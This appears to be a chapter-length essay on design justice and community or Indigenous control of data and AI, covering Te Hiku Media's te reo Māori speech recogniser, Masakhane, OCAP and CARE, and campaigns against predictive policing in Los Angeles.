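In August 2004, hundreds of activists protesting against the Republican National Convention in New York used TXTMob, a group text-messaging service, to share reports of arrests and police movements and decide which street corners to block. Tad Hirsch, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had written TXTMob. The service could not have grown very large, because its code was poor and it avoided charges by sending messages through the phone companies' free email gateways.

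Hirsch later discussed TXTMob with other activist developers, some of whom worked at Odeo, a podcasting company that was running out of money. When Odeo's staff spent a day pitching new ideas, these developers presented TXTMob and explained what had worked at the protests and what hadn't. Twitter grew out of the work that followed. In the better-known version, Jack Dorsey, one of Twitter's founders, describes his idea to colleagues from the top of a playground slide.

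Costanza-Chock uses the story to argue that design justice includes giving credit. Founders get the money and fame, so people come to believe that only founders invent things. As a remedy, Costanza-Chock suggests written agreements on who will own the results, who will be named in press releases and patents, and who will speak to journalists.

Hirsch claims less than the book's summary, which says that anarchist activists created the demo design for Twitter. He says that TXTMob "wasn't Twitter", that Twitter's developers added important things, and that nobody stole anything, because he had shared the code freely. The story is good evidence that social movements contribute to commercial technology, but weaker evidence about marginalised communities, since Hirsch was a student at one of the world's richest universities.

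### From taking part to control

Costanza-Chock objects to user-centred design, in which a team studies and tests a product with its users, because a product's present users are mostly people it already suits. Teams that can't reach anyone else often write personas, which are invented users with a name and a picture. Costanza-Chock looked for a study of whether diverse personas lead to less discriminatory designs and could not find one. They also cite a meta-analysis that discredited disability simulation, in which, for example, a designer who can walk tries out a wheelchair. The designer lacks a wheelchair user's skills, overestimates what wheelchair users have lost, and tends to think about changing the user's body, though the user might prefer changes to the building.

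Universal design aims to make things that everybody can use without adaptation, such as pedestrian crossings that signal with sound as well as light. Costanza-Chock values its gains, many of them won by disabled activists, but argues that any design suits some people better than others, and that calling it universal hides who those people are.

Costanza-Chock comes from the tradition of participatory design and criticises it mainly for leaving power with the professionals, who usually call the meeting, choose the participants and make the decisions. At worst, a company collects a community's ideas in a workshop and sells them back as products. To address rising rents, for example, many participatory projects would bring tenants, landlords, developers and officials together. A design justice team might interview all of them, but organisations representing the tenants at risk of losing their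 homes would then lead its work.

Costanza-Chock asks first for accountability and finally for control. Accountability means the community can hold designers to their promises, for example through a written agreement or a governing council. Control means the community decides whether to build something and what to build, and owns the result. The feminicide alert project was between the two. Activists stopped the researchers from automating the whole job, but the researchers owned the servers and later set the annotators' pay without asking them.

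Costanza-Chock gives two reasons why affected people should control design. The moral reason is that people should lead work on the conditions they live with, and the practical one is that they will have ideas no outsider would. The practical reason draws on Eric von Hippel, a management scholar at MIT, who found that users often modify products themselves because explaining an unusual need to the manufacturer takes too much effort. This is a good reason to put such people on the design team, but it doesn't establish that they should make the final decisions. The case for that depends on the moral reason and on how easily institutions ignore advice. For example, unions told the Indian ministry beforehand that face scans would fail pregnant women, so the ministry already had the knowledge it needed.

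Costanza-Chock's main precedent is the disability rights movement, with its slogan "nothing about us without us". Disabled people used protests, lawsuits, legislation and pressure on standards bodies to make architects and broadcasters change how they worked. Their success shows that outsiders can impose requirements on designers. But they achieved much of it by getting courts and legislatures to set rules for everyone, rather than by taking control of particular projects.

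### Evidence from practitioners and auditors

Costanza-Chock, Wagoner and colleagues (2018), in *#MoreThanCode*, studied people in the United States who use technology for social justice or the public interest. They used participatory action research, in which partner organisations helped set the questions and analyse the answers. According to the Tech for Social Justice Project's *Executive Summary*, the team interviewed 109 people and held 11 focus groups with another 79. Of the 121 who filled in a questionnaire, 45 per cent were people of colour and 48 per cent were women. The team also compiled a database of 732 organisations and projects and collected over 14,500 job advertisements.

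Participants from government, business, charities and social movements described community-led design as the most successful approach. They said that projects without accountability to a community usually failed, and that "parachuting" technologists in from outside rarely worked, though funders often paid for it. One funder had paid for a tool to help poor workers claim a tax credit. Many people used it in English, but almost nobody used it in Spanish or Vietnamese. A user researcher recalled that an iPad self-assessment for elderly people failed completely, and that a brochure made afterwards did much better. Another team added voting to a text-message system for registering voters, without considering that phone companies would then hold a readable record of how people had voted.

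These stories make the failures easy to understand, but the study can't show how often community-led projects succeed. The team sought a diverse group rather than a random sample and asked people what they thought worked. It did not follow two sets of projects and compare their results, and participants had no common measure of success. Community leadership also would not necessarily have caught the voting problem, because that required someone who understood how text messages work.

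The study's first recommendation is to involve communities from the start and set up specific ways to hold projects accountable. For example, funders could ask every applicant for an accountability plan, and community design boards could oversee projects much as review boards oversee research.

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) studied the people who audit algorithms for bias and other harms. They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations that do such audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. According to a blog post, *Algorithmic Justice League audits the auditors*, 65 per cent of auditors thought it important to analyse real-world harm, but only 41 per cent thought it important to include people whom a system might directly harm. Auditors rarely did either in practice.

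Costanza-Chock and colleagues want the law to require independent audits against clear standards, with the main findings public enough for other experts to review. They also want people to be told when an algorithm is making decisions about them, and to have a standard way to report harm. Auditors should involve the people most likely to be harmed, and should themselves be evaluated and possibly accredited. These proposals fall short of community control, because the owner still controls a system after people help audit it, and most of the proposals need a government to enforce them. But they may be more realistic for systems that no community could own. *Design Justice* mentions earlier research by Raji and Buolamwini, which found that public audits naming several companies led those companies to improve their products.

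### Where data feminism would advise something else

Costanza-Chock relies on the same Black feminist thinkers as D'Ignazio and Klein, and also rejects the idea that a neutral expert can design for everyone. The two books differ mostly in emphasis. D'Ignazio and Klein focus on how people can use data to expose and challenge unequal power, while Costanza-Chock focuses on who controls the design process, whether or not it involves data.

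The answers often coincide, but not always. Suppose a researcher obtains records of every failed face match in the Indian food programme, with the date and the centre. An analysis could show where the scan turns away the most women, which is the kind of counterdata that D'Ignazio and Klein admire. The researcher offers the analysis to a union of anganwadi workers, but they decline because some members have been quietly giving food to women who failed the scan, and the records might expose them. The union would like help with a paper form for recording refusals instead.

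On Costanza-Chock's approach, the researcher should probably put the analysis aside and work on the form, because the workers would bear the risk and the researcher's job is to support the way they already get food to people. D'Ignazio and Klein would take the danger seriously as a case of their paradox of exposure, but their principles don't give the union a veto. They might advise publishing totals for whole districts, which would hide individual centres and still embarrass the ministry. This seems better if the totals do protect the workers, because mothers elsewhere would benefit and the union doesn't speak for them. If inspectors could use the totals to identify particular centres, the researcher should accept the union's refusal.

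In a milder case, the two books' advice would be mostly compatible. D'Ignazio's work on feminicide used counterdata and also deferred a good deal to activists.

### Practical objections

Community-led design takes time, which poor people often can't give for free. Costanza-Chock acknowledges this and criticises design contests in which hundreds of people submit ideas unpaid. Costanza-Chock wants community members to receive credit, a share in ownership and, where appropriate, pay. However, the Design Justice Network's ten principles don't mention pay, and the network describes its local groups as volunteer-driven. Participants in *#MoreThanCode* also worried that relying on volunteers kept people out and made projects hard to sustain. Solving this requires a budget. Paying ten residents $30 an hour for three hours a week over 40 weeks would cost $36,000, a trivial sum for an airport scanner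 project but more than many tenants' groups could afford.

Costanza-Chock responds to the complaint that design justice is slow by saying that teams can work quickly or slowly, that the work will get easier as better tools appear, and that a fairer result may be worth the wait. Only the last point answers the objection, and it depends on what people are waiting for. They have a better reply to those who fear design by committee, which is that a team can agree on its aims together and leave the drawing to whoever draws well. Their example of a successful committee design is the internet, but the people who reached consensus on it were mostly engineers who understood each other's work.

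Members of a community also disagree with each other. Costanza-Chock advises designers to work with local organisations that marginalised people lead and can hold to account. This gives designers a starting point, but two such organisations may want opposite things, and many people belong to neither. In the book, Costanza-Chock mostly leaves the hard question of who may speak for a group to political philosophy.

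Some designs have to serve everyone. Costanza-Chock wrote part of the book in a small house in Uruguay with a sleeping loft at the top of a steep ladder. Many people could never climb the ladder, but Costanza-Chock sees nothing wrong with the loft, because those who can reach it enjoy it and the others have a bedroom downstairs. Costanza-Chock does object to the front door. It is the only door, and it is narrow with a six-inch sill, so a wheelchair user can't easily get into the house.

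Travellers can't choose a different airport scanner, so its designers have less excuse for leaving anyone out. But it is hard to say which community should control the scanner, because everybody on the plane has an interest in finding weapons. Trans travellers have no special claim to decide how large a hidden object the machine may miss, but they have a much stronger claim to decide how officers search them and to insist that nobody buys a scanner before testing it on people like them.

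## Community and Indigenous ownership of data and models

A tribe has a clearer claim to its health records, or to recordings of its language, than any community has to an airport scanner. Advocates of data sovereignty think the tribe should govern such data itself. They don't think it is enough for its members to join somebody else's project, even if they are involved from the start and paid well. Participants may help improve a speech model at every workshop, but whoever holds the recordings can still sell them later.

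### Rights that belong to a people

In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University who were studying the tribe's high rate of diabetes. Researchers later also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The consent form was broad, but donors said they had agreed only to research on diabetes. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members of the tribe $700,000 and return the blood.

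A narrower consent form would have addressed the donors' complaint, but the migration research concerned all Havasupai, including those who had never given blood. It implied that their ancestors came from Asia, while the Havasupai hold that they originated in the canyon. A donor can give up her own privacy, but it is much less clear that she can consent for the rest of the tribe. Removing names from the samples wouldn't have helped either, because the findings were about the tribe as a whole.

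Advocates of data sovereignty therefore appeal to collective self-determination, the right of a people to run its own affairs through its own institutions. A people needs information about itself to do this, and outsiders who hold that information can use it to govern them. Tahu Kukutai, who co-founded the Māori data sovereignty network, gives the example of early colonial censuses in New Zealand, which the British used to track how well assimilation was working (Pulitzer Center, *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People*, 2022). On this view, a people's authority over its data is more like a country's authority over its fisheries than a patient's right to keep medical notes private. The people's institutions may then permit a use that some members dislike, or forbid one that others would accept.

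Indigenous data sovereignty can also mean wanting more data. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (Gupta, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 5,712 missing or murdered Indigenous people in the United States, of whom only 116 appeared in federal databases.

### OCAP, CARE and open data

First Nations are the largest of Canada's three groups of Indigenous peoples. In 1998 a committee running a First Nations health survey drew up principles for such research, which the First Nations Information Governance Centre now maintains as OCAP:

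- Ownership: a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information.
- Control: the community may direct every stage of research about it, from the questions to the publication.
- Access: it can see data about itself, whoever holds them, and decides who else may.
- Possession: it keeps the data physically, as a way to protect its ownership.

Possession is the most practical of the four. If a university keeps a survey on its own server, the community's other rights depend on the university honouring them. If the community holds the data itself, it avoids that dependence but needs a secure server and someone to run it.

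*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sets out four principles for Indigenous peoples worldwide, which are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics (CARE). Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from their data and govern it. Data users should help them build their own skills, and should judge harm by Indigenous peoples' values as well as the users' own.

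CARE was meant to complement FAIR, a 2016 set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two are compatible in principle because FAIR allows restricted access. A researcher can publish a description of a dataset and explain how to apply for it. But CARE conflicts with open data in the strict sense, which anyone may use for any purpose. A licence that reserves the benefits for one people doesn't meet that definition, so a funder that insists on open release denies them the authority to control their data.

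Not everyone is equally able to use open data, though its defenders say that it lets others check results and saves them from collecting the same data twice. *Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) describes Bhoomi, an online land registry in the Indian state of Karnataka. Anyone can consult it, and property developers reportedly do so extensively. Critics say it has harmed Dalits, people at the bottom of the caste system, whose long-standing claims to land often don't appear in official records. The report also warns of "parachute research" in Africa, in which foreign researchers take data home and build their careers on it.

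### Teaching a computer to understand te reo Māori

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitāia in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori tribes, or *iwi*. It began broadcasting in 1990 to help revive te reo Māori, the Māori language. An 1867 law had made English the only teaching language for Māori children, and schools later beat pupils for speaking Māori.

The Te Hiku station had decades of recordings, including some of elders born in the late nineteenth century, and wanted to put them online with transcripts. Few people knew the language well enough to transcribe them. A speech recogniser could do it, but training one requires recordings that have already been transcribed. Te Hiku therefore wrote sentences covering the sounds of the language and asked people to read them aloud, so that each new recording came with a transcript. Many learners could do this even if they couldn't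 follow an elder on tape.

Te Hiku offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most. Dance troupes and canoe-racing teams joined in, and one educator recorded 4,000 phrases. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. That is about seven and a half minutes each, so the result depended on many people trusting the station. Te Hiku told them that it would act as guardian and that they would still own their audio.

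Te Hiku used these recordings to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation. The first version was 86 per cent accurate, according to the Pulitzer Center. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data have grown from about 400 hours to 5,000 and that the word error rate has fallen from 27 to 10 per cent. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. The 86 per cent and 27 per cent figures probably come from different tests, since a model that gets 86 per cent of words right would normally have an error rate closer to 14 per cent.

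The 10 per cent comes from a test that Te Hiku made itself. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues explain that they needed their own test because FLEURS, a widely used multilingual test, contained only four Māori speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation. Its sentences were translated from Wikipedia with beginners' mistakes, such as describing heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. Te Hiku's test has 37 speakers, mostly in real conversation, and a separate part for four elders born before 1930. When a new model recognised the elders' speech better but younger speakers' slightly worse, Te Hiku accepted the trade-off because the community had prioritised the older sound.

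Control mattered most when Te Hiku had to decide whether to release a new transcription model. Leoni and colleagues had reduced the earlier model's tendency to lose text when the speaker changed, and the overall error rate fell, but the new model mishandled the local accent. Many northern speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakamua* ("forward") sounds like *hakamua*. Earlier models had spelled it correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

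An average error rate can hide a fault like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a 1,000-word test the new model recovers 60 lost words but makes 40 new errors in northern speech. Its error rate falls by two percentage points, but it gets worse for the five tribes that own it. Te Hiku held the real model back, whereas a company selling to the whole country might well have released it. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter "h", so they added about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional accents and over 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between the two languages. This fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further.

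Outsiders can't check these results. When the conference that published the test asked whether others could reproduce the work, Duncan and colleagues replied that they would not share the test, to protect the community's sovereignty. They acknowledge that the test is also skewed towards northern speech. That suits a northern radio station but makes the 10 per cent figure a less reliable guide to how the model would perform elsewhere.

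### The licence and the refused offers

Te Hiku would not put its archive on YouTube or Facebook because their terms would have given the companies rights over it. It later objected when Duolingo, the language-learning company, and others sought recordings from Māori speakers. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said the people who had beaten the language out of Māori mouths would be selling it back as a service. Keoni Mahelona, its chief technology officer, compared this to "taking our land and selling it back to us". In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names*, Jones also says companies set a much lower standard for pronunciation.

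Te Hiku Media wrote the Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. An organisation that wants the data must agree to respect Māori values, use the data only in ways the speakers consented to, and pass any benefit back to Māori. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) explains that the station didn't make everything open source because most Māori lack the money and equipment to profit from open data, so the gains would go to people who already have both.

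Te Hiku has itself benefited from other people's openness, building its first recogniser on Mozilla's free model and later ones with free software from the chip company Nvidia. It argues that Mozilla and Nvidia can afford to give things away, whereas colonisation has held back Māori development. This is a reasonable defence of different rules for different parties, but it would be weaker if Te Hiku became a large company.

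No other organisation had used Te Hiku's licence by 2022, but others have since borrowed from it. *Development of Automatic Speech Recognition for the Documentation of Cook Islands Māori* describes a speech recogniser for a related language. The recogniser's licence, based on Te Hiku's, allows non-commercial use of the model while its makers keep control of it.

Te Hiku still held this position in November 2025, when *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) reported Jones's call for each community to control its own data and for a network of small, Indigenous-owned computing centres. The idea has spread beyond the station. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that the technologist Amber Craig told an Indigenous technology summit in November 2026 that Māori data should stay in Māori hands. *Maori text to speech model spurns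 big techs values* (Telkom University, 2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that the researchers Keegan and Eng made from under eight hours of good recordings. The voice has a word error rate of 6.78 per cent and can run offline on a local machine.

Te Hiku's independence from companies has depended heavily on the state. In 2019 the government awarded NZ$13 million, or about $1.9 million a year, to Papa Reo, Te Hiku's seven-year project to build language tools, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. The seven years are nearly up. Te Māngai Pāho, the public body that funds Māori broadcasting, expected to lose $16 million in 2026/27, about a quarter of its total funding. The government promises Māori broadcasting $48 million over four years, or $12 million a year if spread evenly, according to New Zealand Government's *Budget invests in the future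 of te reo Māori* (2026).

### Masakhane

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, began in 2019 as a loose network of African researchers, translators and speakers who wanted machine translation for their own languages. Te Hiku is an organisation with an archive and a decision-making process, whereas anyone could join Masakhane online. Organisers wrote a shared program that trained a translation model using free computing from Google. A newcomer could choose a language, load a set of paired sentences, run the program and publish the result for others to improve.

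*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto et al., 2020) reported that the network had produced new translation datasets and baseline results for more than 30 African languages, and that people had judged the translations for about a third of them. Some contributors had no formal training in the field. The study was good evidence that a distributed network could cover many languages quickly, but weaker evidence that the translations were useful, because a baseline only gives later researchers a score to beat.

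Most of the paired sentences came from texts published by the Jehovah's Witnesses, who had translated their magazines into over 300 languages. Religious magazines are a poor guide to how people discuss a hospital appointment. The publisher also owned the texts, so speakers had no rights over one of the largest collections of text in their own languages. Its terms forbade this kind of use, and it refused permission when Masakhane asked, as Okorie and Marivate (2024) recount in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright, Innovation, and Access*.

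Members have since created more data of their own. For *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!*, Adelani and colleagues (2022) had news articles translated into 16 African languages and found that a few thousand well-translated sentences could be enough to adapt a large existing model to a new language or subject. In 2025 the African Next Voices project, which involves researchers from the network and has funding from the Gates Foundation, reported about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages.

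Masakhane has generally favoured openness because volunteers in different countries can't improve each other's work without sharing it. But openness also lets foreign companies take the data without giving anything in return. African legal scholars have proposed a compromise, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence. Its terms give users in developing countries broad rights and call for those in richer countries to share the benefits. The network can still use the data, but someone has to check who the users are, which could be difficult if a foreign company works through a local subsidiary.

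### What is African AI sovereignty?

African researchers discussed sovereignty a great deal at the 2026 Deep Learning Indaba, the continent's main machine learning gathering. *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (Nigatu, 2026) describes a workshop whose participants objected that most efforts focus on data. They argued that sovereignty also requires computing power, storage, funding, a role in policymaking and direct economic returns to local people.

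A hypothetical Kenyan cooperative controls 1,000 hours of recorded speech. It has no suitable computers, so it rents them from an American company. It pays the rent with a grant from a foreign foundation, which requires the cooperative to release the data openly. Another foreign company then trains on the data and sells a voice assistant to the cooperative's members. Everyone has kept to the agreements, but most of the money has left Kenya.

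The argument is convincing about money, but it doesn't make control of data worthless. The cooperative could refuse the grant's conditions or trade access to its data for computing time, and it could do neither if the data were already public. The amount of computing needed also depends on the task. Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that Te Hiku trains its speech recogniser, which has 120 million parameters, on eight powerful processors in what Mahelona called a "derelict" building. A grant might let a cooperative train a model like that, but not a general-purpose one.

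Workshop participants disagreed about how to get the rest. Some pointed to China and India, where governments invested heavily in technology. Others replied that those governments had at times disregarded harm to people and the environment, and that African projects should be allowed to grow slowly around community values. A third suggestion was to persuade African investors to replace Western funders, though African investors may want quick returns just as much as Western ones. Nigatu also calls it "borderline theatrical" to treat merely adding African languages to a large dataset as meaningful inclusion of Africans.

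### Who speaks for a people?

Some of the sharpest criticism of Te Hiku came from another Māori technologist, Karaitiana Taiuru. Taiuru's *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* addresses Te Hiku's complaint that Lionbridge, an international translation company, was colonising the language by collecting it. Taiuru praises the station's work but says it had a conflict of interest because it was competing with Lionbridge to digitise te reo. Taiuru argues that no person or tribe owns the language, and that taxpayers spend heavily to get everyone to use it. Taiuru also considers automated recognition a form of colonisation even when Māori do it, and retells a story in which Māui traps his aunt's voice in a calabash and uses it to call the wind against her will.

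Te Hiku can reply that it claims guardianship over its recordings, not over the language. Other people can still record willing speakers, and Keegan and Eng have built a voice of their own. The station also answers to trustees and five tribes, while most technology companies have no comparable accountability. This is a good defence of its control over the archive, but a less convincing one of its objections to other speakers' dealings with a company, because a Māori speaker from another tribe has no vote on Te Hiku's decisions. The same difficulty arises within a tribe if a member wants to sell her own recordings. Collective ownership needs a rule for such cases, and neither OCAP nor CARE provides one in any detail.

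### Can anyone enforce the licence?

A licence binds people who accept it, but a company can copy recordings from the web without asking. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 1,381 hours of te reo Māori from the web. That is over four times what 2,500 people gave Te Hiku in ten days. In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), members of Te Hiku's team objected to OpenAI's use of their language, but they had little power beyond publicity. To sue, a community would first have to show which recordings the company had copied and prove its own rights in them. The speaker, broadcaster or publisher often holds the copyright instead, and some countries allow copying for training.

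Te Hiku arguably protects its training data less through the licence than by keeping it on its own machines. A company that wants the labelled recordings has to ask for them, and the licence then sets the terms. OCAP's principle of possession works the same way. But possession does not protect material already online, and listeners can in principle record anything the station streams. To protect that material, communities need legislation, which they must seek from the governments whose authority over their data they dispute.

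### Do closed data hold a language back?

A language needs new speakers, and young people choose the language that works on their phones. If companies can't get good recordings, they may offer poor te reo or none. Te Hiku recognises this risk, and Jones and Mahelona expect to work with large companies eventually because a website can't do what a phone's built-in assistant does. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* also acknowledges that communities afraid of exploitation sometimes keep knowledge from their own people, which stops it being passed on.

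Te Hiku controls how others use its data and tools. Developers can use the tools over the internet without getting the recordings, and an education company has used them in a pronunciation app. A Cook Islands researcher who built on Te Hiku's te reo data reached roughly 70 per cent accuracy with only tens of hours of recordings. University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a sound archive trying out Te Hiku's transcription. These projects show that closed data can still be used. But there is no record of projects that never started because somebody didn't know the right people or didn't want to ask, so their number is unknown.

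How much a community loses by closing off its data also depends on how many people speak its language. Te reo has about 71,000 highly proficient speakers and a government that pays for language technology. Makah, an Indigenous language of the Pacific Northwest, has around a dozen speakers, and the usual methods may not work on its long compound words. Its speakers may need outside engineers more than Māori do, which weakens their negotiating position. But a group that small can also meet in person to decide what it is willing to share.

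## Refusing to build and refusing to be counted

Te Hiku kept its recordings from large companies but still built a speech recogniser. Other groups think some systems shouldn't exist, whoever owns them, and refuse to build them, supply data to them or be measured by them.

Suppose a police force asks a panel of residents to improve software that predicts crime. The panel might persuade the force to remove a biased field or publish the error rate. But officers could still stop the same young men on the same streets, now with better software, and the police could tell critics that the community took part. Advocates of refusal conclude that people who object to a system's purpose should try to stop the system rather than improve it. That follows for anyone who has already judged the purpose wrong, but residents may well disagree about whether it is.

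### The Manifest-No

In August 2019, ten scholars met at the University of Michigan and drafted the *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (Cifor, Garcia et al., 2019), which pairs every refusal with a commitment. For example, they refuse to let anyone use data about people forever, and commit to retiring data that no longer serve the people they describe. They also refuse "work about minoritized people" and commit to working with and for them.

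*The Feminist Data Manifest-NO* (Sutherland, Cifor and colleagues, 2023) reprints all 32 points of the full version with commentary. One point rejects racist predictive policing, and another rejects treating predictions as better than a community's own way of making decisions. In the commentary, Jas Rault describes refusal as a "no" to being included on a coercive institution's terms and a "yes" to Indigenous control of information. Rault's example is Pollution Reporter, an app that a University of Toronto laboratory designed in 2019 for people living near the oil refinery in Sarnia, Ontario. It lets them report pollution and connect it with illness but collects no data about them, so they can complain without handing over a medical history.

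Refusal in this sense is compatible with a good deal of data work. The declaration is harder to apply than to agree with, though, because it gives no test for deciding whether a system should be stopped or fixed. Its claim that people "most screwed over by data" understand data best is also too strong. In Los Angeles, for example, campaigners had to obtain police records to learn how a system picked people out.

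### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in the Skid Row district, has campaigned against surveillance by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) since 2011 and wants to abolish policing. The LAPD began Operation LASER in the same year, comparing it to a surgeon removing tumours. Analysts used crime maps to choose zones where more officers would patrol, and the department drew up lists of "chronic offenders" for officers to watch.

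The lists ranked people by points. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who observed the department, reported in 2017 that a person got five points for each of several factors, such as a violent record or being on parole, and one point for each police contact. Suppose two men on parole start with five points each. Officers patrolling a LASER zone stop one of them seven times in a year and find nothing. He then has 12 points while the other man has 5, and the higher score gives officers a reason to stop him again. The Coalition described a "racist feedback loop" of this kind in a 2018 report, which drew on residents' testimony, a survey and newly released police documents, according to The Intercept (2018).

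The Coalition wanted to end the points system, not improve it. Community Resource Hub's *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018), a summary of the report, explains that the group did not want more "transparency" or "oversight" of an institution it considers violent by design. In MoveOn's petition *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol and Operation LASER Immediately!*, campaigners demanded that the LAPD scrap both LASER and PredPol, a commercial product that predicted where crimes would happen. But they also called for the department's inspector general to audit the two programmes.

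The inspector general's report, published in March 2019, found that officers had used inconsistent criteria to label people and that 112 of the 637 people in the offender database had no points, a figure cited in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025). MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* reports that records of how long officers spent in the target areas were too vague to show whether the programmes had any effect on crime.

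The department had already stopped issuing the lists in August 2018, without telling the public. It ended the rest of LASER in April 2019, the day after police commissioners questioned such programmes at a public meeting. *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that a police spokesman gave inconsistent data as the reason, and that a commissioner thanked the community members who had long raised concerns. Police chief Michel Moore still credited the programmes with the lowest crime rates in years, although the audit had just shown that his department couldn't know whether they were responsible.

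The campaign probably deserves much of the credit for ending LASER. It also benefited from the kind of oversight it distrusts, because the inspector general could examine records that the Coalition had to sue for. Its role in ending PredPol a year later is less clear. BuzzFeed News quotes a memo in which Moore attributed the decision to the city's finances during the pandemic rather than to activists' concerns, but opposition at public meetings may well have influenced his choice of what to cut.

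### What replaced LASER and PredPol

The LAPD went back to older ways of concentrating officers in high-crime areas, according to Courthouse News. In the month it dropped PredPol, it announced a framework called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica and began selling its product as a police accountability tool. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* recounts this and argues that reformers help the police absorb criticism and carry on. Its best evidence is an email about Brian Hofer, who runs a group that promotes rules for approving police technology. Hofer had told the LAPD that under his model "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected". The remark doesn't prove that such rules are useless, since police might withdraw or soften their worst proposals before a vote, but it is a poor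 argument for them as a safeguard.

The same pattern has continued with number-plate cameras. In May 2026 the Coalition sued the LAPD for records of its dealings with Flock Safety, which ran 138 such cameras in the city, and Knock LA describes Coalition members raising the matter at the police commission week after week. In July the department announced that it would not renew its agreement with Flock because of civil liberties concerns. Rogelberg (2026), in *LAPD was one of Flock Safety’s biggest government customers*, reports that less than a week later it was negotiating a new one, under which the LAPD would own all the data and Flock could neither pass them on nor train AI on them. In October a city council motion to block a trial of plate readers from another company, Axon, won by 9 votes to 6 but fell one short of the ten it needed, according to Rainey (2026) in *LA City Council allows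 LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*. *Divided LA Council Moves Ahead with ALPR Pilot Program* (2026) reports that the councilman behind the motion wanted further safeguards, so even this majority was not voting for abolition.

The Coalition has helped to end particular programmes, which must matter to anyone who was on the list, but the police still use data to decide where to go. A strict reformer might have achieved as much. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the National Academies workshop that police should have to prove a tool is non-discriminatory before they use it, and should let outsiders audit it. LASER would surely have failed that test. Reformers and the Coalition disagree about a tool that passes, such as one that reduces burglaries and makes equally few mistakes about every group. Shakeer Rahman of the Coalition told the same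 workshop that weighing the costs and benefits of such tools is a political question with no scientific answer, and that the money should go to things like housing and education.

If the question is political, it matters what residents want. Lu et al. (2024) surveyed over 2,000 people in Detroit about Project Green Light, which connects cameras at local businesses to the police. Black residents, women and older people in particular reported feeling safer with the cameras. The survey makes it hard to assume that a campaign against surveillance represents the neighbourhood it comes from. However, feeling safer isn't evidence that cameras prevent crime, and residents might prefer better street lighting if offered it.

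### Would abolitionists use AI?

Some people who want to abolish prisons are willing to use AI. Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Abolition?*, interviewed nine Americans who practise restorative or transformative justice, which brings together people who have been harmed and those who harmed them to work out how to repair the damage without punishment. Seven of the nine were people of colour. Six interviewees later joined a "dreaming session", where they heard a short introduction to AI and imagined how technology might help them mediate a fictional conflict.

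They mostly wanted help with office work, such as drafting agendas and emails. They also suggested using AI to record sessions, analyse the tone of a conversation, and produce statistics for funders, who tend to ask "how many people did you help?" None of these uses would have the AI deal directly with the people in a dispute.

Wang and colleagues then turned the practitioners' principles into 12 questions for judging a language model's answers. One is whether an answer avoids words like "punishment" and "should", and another is whether it helps people explore alternatives when the courts would make matters worse. Annotators would compare pairs of answers and rate each one on a five-point scale. The team had not yet tested any models or built a tool when it wrote the paper, and it reports no use of AI that the practitioners rejected outright. It concluded that AI could be made to serve a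 community that the field usually excludes.

The study is a weak test of refusal. The project's stated aim was to design and deploy a system based on a language model, so the team asked what would make practitioners comfortable with AI, and a practitioner who wanted nothing to do with it had little reason to take part. The team should also have examined the idea of recording sessions more closely. Someone who admits to an assault in a recorded restorative meeting may be creating evidence, and a prosecutor could demand the transcript unless state law protects the conversation. The practitioners' best argument for recording was that they need figures to get funding, a common reason for collecting data that might later hurt someone.

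### The paradox of exposure

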